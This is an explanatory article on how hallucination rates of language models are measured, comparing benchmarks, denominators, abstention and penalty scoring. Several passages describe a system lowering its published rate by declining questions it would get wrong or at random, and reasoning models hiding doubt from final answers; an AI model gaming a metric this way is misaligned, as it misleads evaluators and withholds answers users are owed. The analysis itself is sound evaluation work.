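# How to report language-model hallucination rates: abstention, provenance and expiry

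## What does a hallucination rate measure?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, which words are likely to come next. It is mostly accurate on well-documented subjects, but on obscure ones it can make up a date of birth or a court ruling in the same fluent, confident wording. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

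Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination. They also use the word for a statement that goes beyond the document a user gave the system to work from, even if the statement is true.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) do not accept the first half of that definition. In *HalluLens*, they reserve the word "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it is given, and they treat plain falsehood as a separate problem called factuality. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games, its answer is wrong but is not a hallucination on their account, because it is consistent with the training data. If a user supplies a document that puts the latest Games in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination,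 even though Paris is where they were really held. The distinction makes sense, but few people outside a developer can inspect the training data, and Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for it. In practice, a tester has to check answers against either a reference answer or a supplied text.

A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers that fail such a check. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. The idea sounds simple, so a reader may not think to ask what the denominator is.

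### From web pages to a percentage

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the technical document that accompanied the GPT-5 models, listed a hallucination rate of 0.26 for a small model, GPT-5-thinking-mini. The process that produced this figure started with a collection of web pages.

SimpleQA is a suite (a fixed set of test questions) of 4,326 short factual items. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A human annotator wrote each question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. These pages were the source corpus, the documents from which people drew the questions and reference answers. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at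 least two different websites. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Annotators could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. They had to specify "which city" or "which company". A typical question in the suite is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno).

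The questions also had to be hard. While writing each question, the annotator looked at responses from four OpenAI models and started again with a new question unless at least one of the four was wrong. A SimpleQA rate is an error rate on questions that people selected because models fail on them, so a rate of 26% doesn't mean that a chatbot's next statement has a 26% chance of being false.

Next, a build answers the suite. The build is the exact system under test: the model version, settings, prompt, tools and any index of documents it can search. OpenAI ran GPT-5-thinking-mini without web access. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with tools switched on scored close to perfect on a cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of the suite. SimpleQA figures for builds with and without search can therefore hardly be compared.

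In most suites of this size, another language model then grades the responses. SimpleQA's grader receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and labels the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues illustrate the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the match up online. An abstention is therefore any response that gives no answer to the question, and all other responses are attempts, whether right or wrong.

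Somebody has to decide where a hesitant wrong answer stops and an abstention starts, and different testers have decided differently. Take a response that offers three candidate pairs of names for Barack Obama's children and settles on none. The original SimpleQA instructions tell the grader to mark it incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the same kind of response counts as not attempted. A model with a habit of listing possibilities would see its error rate fall under the new instructions without changing a word of its output. (Graders also make plain mistakes, which add to the uncertainty of any figure.)

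Some suites have a fourth label. One is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its pipeline has the same stages as SimpleQA's, but more of the work is automated. A program built on GPT-5 writes questions from authoritative publications, then revises or removes any that are ambiguous, too easy or answerable only by someone who has read that particular source. The model under test is instructed to say so if it does not know the answer. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the responses and can label them partially correct. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "28.0" is incorrect, while "25" is partially correct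 because it is accurate but less precise than the question required.

The last stage is to divide the number of wrong answers by a chosen denominator. In the full breakdown OpenAI published in September 2025, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Over 4,326 questions, that is roughly 950 correct answers, 1,125 wrong ones and 2,250 abstentions. The system card's "hallucination rate" of 0.26 is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions. Rates for other suites use different denominators.

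### Memory, documents and long answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test recall from memory. The model gets only a question, and the grader compares the model's short answer with a reference answer. An error in either test is a false statement about the world.

A different kind of test supplies a document and checks whether the model stays within it. The best-known ranking based on such a test comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Its current version uses more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model receives each article with an instruction to summarise it using only the information it contains. Vectara's detection model then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below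 0.5. Vectara excludes articles that the model declines to summarise from this calculation, and reports the share of articles summarised as a separate "answer rate".

In this test, adding a fact that is absent from the article counts as an error even if the fact is true, because it breaks the instruction. The test suits people who build retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which fetch documents and have a model answer from them. RAG alone does not eliminate these errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's research account of its ranking, starts from the observation that models introduce unsupported or contradictory material even when given the relevant text.

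Testers check long answers claim by claim, because a biography or a research report may contain dozens of factual claims and can be right about most of them. In the long-answer part of HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, one model splits each response into small verifiable claims, a search step finds Wikipedia passages relevant to each claim, and a model decides whether the passages support it. OpenAI used a similar procedure for GPT-5. Its o3 model listed the claims in a response, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure.

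The pieces can differ in size from one test to the next. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues divide a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into three claims: it has a chrysanthemum design, a white background and a square shape. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking the long reports that AI research agents write, labels whole sentences as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, and a fault in any part determines the label for the entire sentence. If the flag were not square, the sentence would count as one error in three claims under *HalluLens* and one error in one sentence under *DeepFact*.

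In a long answer, a model can abstain by leaving out whatever it is unsure of, as well as by declining the whole request, and no grader will mark the omission as "not attempted". If a measure counts only the share of claims that hold up, it will favour a model that writes two safe sentences and stops. To address this, Bang and colleagues add a recall score, which compares the number of supported claims in a response with a target of 32.

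The three kinds of test count different objects (answers, summaries, claims) and check them against different references, so their rates are not directly comparable. For example, when Vectara launched its new dataset, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 3.3%. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that the same model answered 84% of the questions and got 12.1% of those answers right, an error rate of about 88% when it answered. Both rates exclude refusals from the denominator, so the formula does not explain the gap. On Vectara's test the model had to summarize a text it could see, whereas on SimpleQA Verified it had to recall obscure facts that it mostly did not know.

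One test can't stand in for another when ranking models, because the scales differ by more than a constant factor. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models separately on memory and on faithfulness to a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on memory, with 57.1% accuracy, and fourteenth on documents, with 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on documents, with 69.9%, and ninth on memory, with 30.7%. A company that chose o3 to summarise contracts because of its memory score would have picked one of the two lowest-ranked models on the more relevant test.

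Tests of short and long answers from memory can also give different results. In HalluLens, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave a wrong answer to 27% of the short questions it attempted, and GPT-4o to 45%. In the long-answer test Llama did worse, with about 43% of its claims lacking support, against 29% of GPT-4o's. The two tests use different questions, and the long-answer test leaves out the most obscure topics, so the choice of questions could explain some of this reversal. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) avoided this problem by asking 16 models the same factual questions both in isolation and as parts of a longer request, 600 queries in all. They found systematic mismatches between the short and long answers. A model may give Einstein's year of birth correctly when that is the only question and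 get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where in the answer a fact appeared, and errors tended to come after earlier errors.

The choice of unit changes the result even within a single set of long answers. When OpenAI graded responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 65% lower than o3's measured by claims, and 78% lower measured by responses with at least one major error. For the faster model GPT-5-main, the reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% and 44%. The unit is not the only difference between the two measures, because the claim count includes minor errors and the response count does not. Rates per response can be far higher than rates per claim. If 2% of claims were false and errors fell independently, an answer with 30 claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one false claim. Errors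 tend to cluster, so the true chance would probably be lower, but the 2% alone is not enough to calculate it.

### Three rates from the same counts

Even when the suite of short questions, the build and the grader are all fixed, the phrase "hallucination rate" has three meanings in current use. Let C be the number of correct answers, I the number of incorrect answers, A the number of abstentions and N the number of questions, so that N = C + I + A.

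The overall error rate is I / N. A reader can use it to estimate how many false answers the model would give on the whole suite. OpenAI reported this rate in the system card, although the accompanying text describes SimpleQA as a measure of accuracy on attempted answers.

The error rate when answering is I / (C + I). Bang and colleagues define their hallucination rate for short questions this way, and Vectara's figure is the equivalent for summaries. It equals 100% minus what Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted". This is the rate to use when deciding whether to believe an answer the model has already given.

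Artificial Analysis uses the wrong share of non-correct responses, I / (I + A), where I is the number of incorrect answers and A is the number of abstentions. Jackson and colleagues also count partial answers, P, and write it as I / (P + I + A). Neither formula includes correct answers. Jackson and colleagues intend the measure to show how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

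OpenAI's figures from September 2025 show how far apart these can be. Both models date from that year, so the figures are too old to guide a choice of model now, but OpenAI published all three shares for each, which makes the arithmetic easy to check. GPT-5-thinking-mini, as given above, answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

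| Rate | Formula | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | I / N | 26 / 100 = 26% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| Error rate when answering | I / (C + I) | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | I / (I + A) | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

Every cell in the table counts as a "hallucination rate" under some published definition. GPT-5-thinking-mini has the lower rate in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the row. o4-mini's overall error rate is nearly three times as high, while its error rate when answering is 1.4 times as high. Even so, an answer from GPT-5-thinking-mini is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Anyone who compared one developer's 26% with another's 76% without checking the denominators could credit a model with an advantage that comes mostly from the difference in formulas.

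The same pattern appears in results from Haas and colleagues, who tested both models on SimpleQA Verified. The same calculation on their table gives rates of 23%, 57% and 28% for GPT-5 mini (their name for the model) and 74%, 76% and 95% for o4-mini, in the order of the table above.

Coverage is the share of questions attempted, (C + I) / N, and the overall error rate equals coverage multiplied by the error rate when answering. For GPT-5-thinking-mini that is 48% of 54%, or 26%. The overall error rate can never exceed either of the other rates, because it has the largest denominator. A system can also lower it by declining more questions, without answering the rest more accurately.

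The other two rates have the same numerator, and their denominators differ only in whether they include C or A. If a model abstains more often than it answers correctly, its wrong share of non-correct responses will be lower than its error rate when answering. If it abstains less often, the order reverses. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains on 52 and answers 22 correctly, so its hallucination rate is lower by the Artificial Analysis definition than by the HalluLens one. o4-mini abstains on one and answers 24 correctly, so its rate is higher by the Artificial Analysis definition.

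### The trouble with leaving out correct answers

Unlike the other two rates, the wrong share of non-correct responses can give two models the same score even though one is wrong more often, both per question asked and per answer given. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model X answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Model Y answers 20 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 60. X's rate is 10/40 and Y's is 20/80, so both score 25%. But Y makes twice as many errors on the same questions, and half of its answers are wrong, compared with one in seven of X's.

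This happens because the denominator shrinks as a model learns more. Suppose 40 of Y's 60 abstentions become correct answers while its 20 errors stay the same. Y now has 60 correct answers, 20 errors and 20 abstentions. It is a better model by any ordinary standard, but its rate has doubled from 25% to 50%. At the extreme, a model that answers 99 questions correctly, gets one wrong and never abstains has a rate of 100%.

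This happens with real models too. Jackson and colleagues report that Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, while Grok 4 had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 64%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not correct gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, about 22% for Haiku and about 39% for Grok 4. Haiku had the lower hallucination rate and made fewer errors in total, but its answers were less likely to be correct. It gave more wrong answers than right ones, while Grok 4 gave about as many right as wrong.

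The rate is meant to measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, separately from how much it knows, rather than to count errors. This is useful to someone who wants to send hard questions to a search tool. But the rate only approximates this tendency, because it treats every question the model did not answer correctly as one it did not know. A lucky guess is left out of the denominator even though the model was guessing, and an abstention on a question the model would have got right is included and counts as a success.

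Jackson and colleagues publish the hallucination rate alongside accuracy and an index that penalizes errors by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. A different model can lead on each measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised suite that the company launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads on the index with 54. Argon is not among the top three on the index, where the third-place score is 46. If Argon had answered half the questions correctly, a 4% rate would mean errors on only 2% of all questions and an index of 48, enough to tie for second. Its accuracy must therefore be below half, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on most of the questions it did not get right.

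## How can a system lower its rate by declining to answer?

A system that declines every question makes no errors, so its overall error rate is 0%. The wrong share of its non-correct responses is also 0%, because they are all abstentions. Its error rate when answering is undefined, because it is zero errors divided by zero answers.

A model can lower its published hallucination rate by declining more questions, even if it has learned nothing. In the extreme case, a program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but is useless. The model in the table below would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all. Each row shows it declining a different set of questions.

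| Questions declined | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Overall error rate | Error rate when answering | Wrong share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 50 at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 40% | 29% |
| All but the 20 easiest | 19 | 1 | 80 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| The 40 it would get wrong | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

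Declining half the questions at random takes no skill, yet it halves the overall error rate and cuts the wrong share of non-correct responses from 100% to 29%. The error rate when answering stays at 40%, because random declining removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion. To lower that rate, a model has to decline harder questions more often than easier ones. A model that answers only the 20 easiest questions scores well on all three rates, but it withholds 41 correct answers to avoid 39 errors.

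The bottom two rows are 60 correct answers apart, and two of the three rates are 0% for both.

If a model declines a question it would have got wrong, all three rates fall. If it declines one it would have got right, the overall error rate stays the same, and the error rate when answering rises because errors make up a larger share of the answers given. The wrong share of non-correct responses still falls, because the abstention is added to the denominator. For example, if the model in the first row declined 40 of the questions it would have got right, it would still make 40 errors, but its wrong share would drop from 100% to 50%.

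### Low rates on real leaderboards

In mid-September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. The next-lowest rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra led with 44 on the index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 1%. This means that for every hundred questions it failed to get right, it gave about one wrong answer and declined or half-answered the other 99. The rate does not show how many questions the model got right, but the index sets a ceiling. The third-best score was 43 and MiniCPM5-1B was not in the top three, so its accuracy cannot have been above about 44%, and it must have declined or half-answered more than half of the suite. Its accuracy was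 probably far lower, since a model this small can store few obscure facts. If it was 5%, for example, the 6,000 questions would divide into 300 correct answers, 57 errors and 5,643 abstentions or partial answers, for an index of 4.

Abstention shares make such cases much easier to interpret, and *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for 25 models. Its program picks random entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. A small language model identifies the abstentions. The program then compares every other response with a description of the entity and labels it "aligned" if the two are similar enough and hallucinated otherwise.

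Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave an aligned response to 38.80% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Abstention accounts for the whole difference, because Llama declined 31.20% of the questions and Gemma only 2.53%. When Robertson and colleagues leave abstentions out of the denominator, the rates rise to 43.64% for Llama and 60.21% for Gemma. Llama's rate is then about a quarter lower than Gemma's, instead of about half.

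Llama's abstentions were useful here, since a user would have received as many sound overviews from it as from Gemma and about half as many false ones. We can't tell from the published shares whether it abstained on the right questions. If both models could have answered the same number of questions correctly, Llama declined only questions it would have got wrong, but if Llama could have answered more, it would have got some of the declined questions right.

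At this first check, GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate in the benchmark, at 7.69% of its attempts, slightly below GPT-5's 8.20%. But GPT-5-mini declined 49.67% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 10.07%. So although their hallucination rates were similar, GPT-5 gave an aligned response to about 83% of all questions and GPT-5-mini to about 46%.

A model can decline many questions and still have a high hallucination rate. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, and about half of its remaining responses failed the check. Robertson and colleagues say that GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstain so often that they become less useful.

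### Declined documents

The same problem arises when a model works from a supplied text. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate, so a model could keep its rate low by refusing the difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the answer rate, which would drop if a model did this. A refusal is sometimes the proper response, and Vectara's prompt gives the model a sentence to use when an article is unreadable, irrelevant or has too little content to summarise. Vectara's launch chart of the 25 best models included only those that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

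That cut-off prevents a model from lowering its rate by declining a large share of the articles, but it still allows 386 refusals in a set of 7,731. Their effect on the rate depends on which articles the model declines. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles. A model that hallucinated in 4% of its summaries of the 3,792 simple articles and 12% of its summaries of the 3,939 complex ones would have an overall rate of 8.1%. If it declined 386 complex articles at random, its rate would fall only to 7.9%. If it declined 386 articles that it would have misreported, its rate would fall to 3.3%. The answer rate would be 95% in both cases. No model can predict its own errors that well, but one that predicted them moderately well would have a rate between those two, and the two published numbers would not show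 how much its refusals had lowered it.

If all 386 refusals fell among the longest tenth of the articles, the model would have declined half of that group. A hospital buying a model to summarise long patient records could not see this from the overall answer rate of 95%, but separate answer rates for long and complex articles would reveal it. Comparing two models only on the articles both summarised would also remove the advantage either gains by refusing.

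An answer rate also doesn't distinguish refusals of garbled text from refusals of clear text. Vectara publishes the average summary length too, which helps identify models that hold back by writing very little.

### Legal research tools in 2024

In spring 2024, two RAG-based research products for American lawyers had similar hallucination rates, though one gave more than three times as many accurate answers as the other. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested the products, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, on 202 legal questions that had been publicly registered beforehand. LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" at the time.

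The researchers graded every response by hand. They called a response hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim it was cited for. They called it accurate if it was correct and properly cited, and incomplete if it refused to answer, did not address the question, or made correct claims without citing authority for them.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one question in six. In the 2025 journal version, Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and incomplete on 18%, while Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on 19% and incomplete on 62%. Excluding the incomplete responses, roughly one in five of Lexis+ AI's answers was hallucinated, compared with about half of Ask Practical Law AI's. A lawyer who knew only the overall hallucination rates would have thought the products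 equally reliable.

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In a statement that the librarian Gary Price (2024) reprinted, the company said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law (statutes and court decisions), and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. But Magesh and colleagues record that the company three times refused the researchers access to a Thomson Reuters tool they could not otherwise test. It provided access after they released their first results.

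The Westlaw tool was tested in late May 2024. It answered 41% of the questions accurately (42% in the paper's introduction) and 25% incompletely. It hallucinated on about a third, nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI or Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters had recommended the Westlaw tool, which gave more correct answers than Ask Practical Law AI but also more false ones. Length may explain part of this. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more chances for error.

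The objection was fair with regard to the refusals. Ask Practical Law AI could search only articles by the company's own lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues themselves blame this narrow retrieval corpus for its many incomplete responses. If the answer was not in those articles, declining was right. The objection does not excuse the product's wrong answers.

All of these figures are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second-generation version soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study includes neither West's CoCounsel nor LexisNexis's Protégé, both of which it dates to 2025. Both vendors disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but a commentary that LLRX quotes criticizes the vendors for not making their data public. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors, including false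 quotations, in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases it cited were real. The ruling is evidence that such errors still reach courts, but it doesn't show how often.

### When declining is right

A system should still decline when it does not know the answer. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, encourages guessing instead, because a guess can raise it but never lower it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini while giving nearly three times as many wrong answers.

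*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, sorts the good reasons to decline into three kinds. The question may be unanswerable because it is ambiguous, lacks context or asks for something nobody could know; the model may be too unsure of its answer; or the request may be unsafe or otherwise improper. A designer scores each of these from 0 to 1. The system abstains completely if any score is 0, answers in full if all three are 1, and otherwise does what the designer has chosen.

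All the questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have answers, so they test only how a model handles questions it doesn't know the answer to. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is built around unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that a vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or say that the dose depends on it.

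The benchmark combines 17 existing datasets, chosen from a shortlist of 82, with three new ones. The new datasets contain maths and science questions from other popular benchmarks, with the background information deleted so that only the final question remains. In total, the benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some ask about events after the model's training. Others are matters of opinion, leave out a necessary fact, or don't make the user's intention clear.

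Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and measured mainly recall, the share of questions calling for abstention that a model declined to answer. A system that declines every question would score 100% on recall, so they also measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were on such questions. Precision was generally high, but recall was weaker, ranging from almost perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost zero on a set of medical ones.

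Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Meta's Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Since larger models generally do better on ordinary benchmarks, this suggests that doing well on those benchmarks and recognising an unanswerable question are fairly separate abilities, at least in models trained like these.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science, where the reasoning models had improved. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. In some cases they expressed doubt in the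 intermediate steps but left it out of the final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is a training reward that favours definite answers.

It is unclear how far this carries over to current systems. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, the main comparison rests on two pairs, and the small model used to classify responses as abstentions matched human labels only 88% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on 52% of SimpleQA, so reasoning training evidently does not have to make a model answer everything, although declining an obscure question is a different task from noticing that a question has no answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with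 no significant loss of precision.

Over-abstention means declining a question that the system would have answered correctly, and neither precision nor recall measures it directly. Precision depends on whether the question has an answer, not on whether the model can give it. For example, the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award is on record. A model that can't name the winner is right to decline, but under AbstentionBench's definition this abstention would count against its precision. To judge whether the model should have answered, a tester needs some evidence of what it would have said, for example from asking again and telling it to give its best guess.

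Developers face the same trade-off in training. Wen and colleagues cite two studies in which fine-tuning models on examples of abstention made them wrongly refuse more often. Both teams reduced the problem with a further round of training that favoured answering known questions and declining unknown ones.

### Vague and partial answers

A system can avoid being wrong without saying "I don't know". It can give a century where the question asked for a year, answer half of the question, or write "I can't be certain, but it may have been Chicago". Graders disagree about how to score such responses. Magesh and colleagues count an incomplete answer as correct if what it says is right. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response that answers only some parts of the question as an abstention. Jackson and colleagues count neither partial answers nor refusals as hallucinations when calculating their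 hallucination rate. Graders also disagree about irrelevant answers. Magesh and colleagues treat them as refusals, while Wen and colleagues say that ignoring or reframing a question is not abstention.

The way partial answers are graded can change an error rate more than a new model does. Suppose that of 100 responses, 40 are fully correct, 20 are wrong, 20 are plain refusals and 20 are partial answers. If the grader counts the partial answers as correct, the error rate when answering is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If it counts them as abstentions, the rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. If it counts them as wrong, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

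## How should the cost of abstaining be scored and reported?

To judge whether a system declines too often, a tester has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing correct one. Losing ten correct answers to avoid two errors is not worthwhile if the errors would have been misspelt band names, but it probably is if they would have been wrong drug doses. None of the three hallucination rates includes this weighting, so a system can lower two of them by declining questions at random.

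The usual scoring system gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when p is above the threshold t = L / (1 + L). The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 how a pattern-recognition system should trade errors against rejections, meaning inputs that it leaves unlabelled.

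| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Error rate when answering at which the total score is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

The last column follows from the score for a whole suite, (C − L × I) / N, which is above zero only when the error rate on attempted questions is below 1 / (1 + L). A system that always abstains scores zero. At L = 9 the threshold is 10%, so a system that gets 15% of its attempts wrong scores lower than one that always abstains.

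Scoring an abstention as zero only sets a reference point, since a user who gets no answer has usually lost something. L is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one, both measured relative to an abstention. Say an employee asks an internal assistant about the expenses policy. A correct answer takes her no further time, an abstention means she spends 10 minutes looking it up, and a wrong answer means she spends 40 minutes undoing a claim. Then L is (40 − 10) / 10, or 3, and the assistant should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If looking it up took 30 minutes, a wrong answer would still take 40 minutes to undo, but L would be (40 − 30) / 30, or a third, and the threshold would drop to 25% because an abstention would lose her more time.

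### Why accuracy favours guessing

Accuracy is the special case where L is 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this choice of penalty is a large part of why hallucinations persist. The article appeared in the 28 May 2026 issue of *Nature*, and three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

Its formal claim is that under accuracy scoring, whatever a test-taker believes about a question, some guess earns more on average than abstaining, which earns 0.

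That is true of a test-taker trying to maximise its score, but a language model answering a user isn't doing that. Scoring affects the model's behaviour through developers, who choose training data, methods and model versions partly by benchmark results. Kalai and colleagues assert this step but do not test it. Their own example, the pair of OpenAI models compared earlier, suggests that developers can resist this pressure, since OpenAI released the more cautious GPT-5-mini even though it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini. In their run, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. (OpenAI's own run of GPT-5-mini had more answers of both kinds.) Any penalty per wrong answer above 4.6 / 56, or about 0.08, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

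Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring is by examining the ten benchmarks on four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs on which a faulty patch and an abstention both count as failures. The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4, the grade for a reply that doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6.

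Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. HELM, the collection behind one of those leaderboards, also has tests outside its main leaderboard where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But the ten were among the benchmarks developers quoted when they released models, so the finding matters more than the sample size suggests.

OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Accuracy doesn't reflect this ranking because it scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers is consistent with the ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. A common choice is L = 1, which gives the net score, or correct answers minus wrong ones. Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.6, and the index of Jackson and colleagues is the same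 calculation on a scale from −100 to 100. Kalai and colleagues consider its 50% confidence threshold arguably better than a threshold of zero but wrong for many uses. The harm from a wrong answer varies, since an invented capacity limit for a lift could kill someone but an invented expansion of an acronym does little damage.

### Telling the model the penalty

Testers have traditionally applied penalties when marking, without telling the model how many points an error will lose. Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the scoring rule in the question, and they call a question with such a rule an open rubric. For the net score, testers would add that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, they would add that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

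A tester can also express the penalty as a reward for abstaining, scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention t and an error 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, so the incentives are identical. With t = 0.75, for example, an error then scores −0.75 / 0.25, or −3. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their experiment because they find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense to answer only when more than 75% sure. A small trial with the penalty wording gave similar results.

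A stated rule can change a ranking even without a penalty. When the question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of SimpleQA unanswered and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower than o4-mini's in the ordinary run because it abstained more often.

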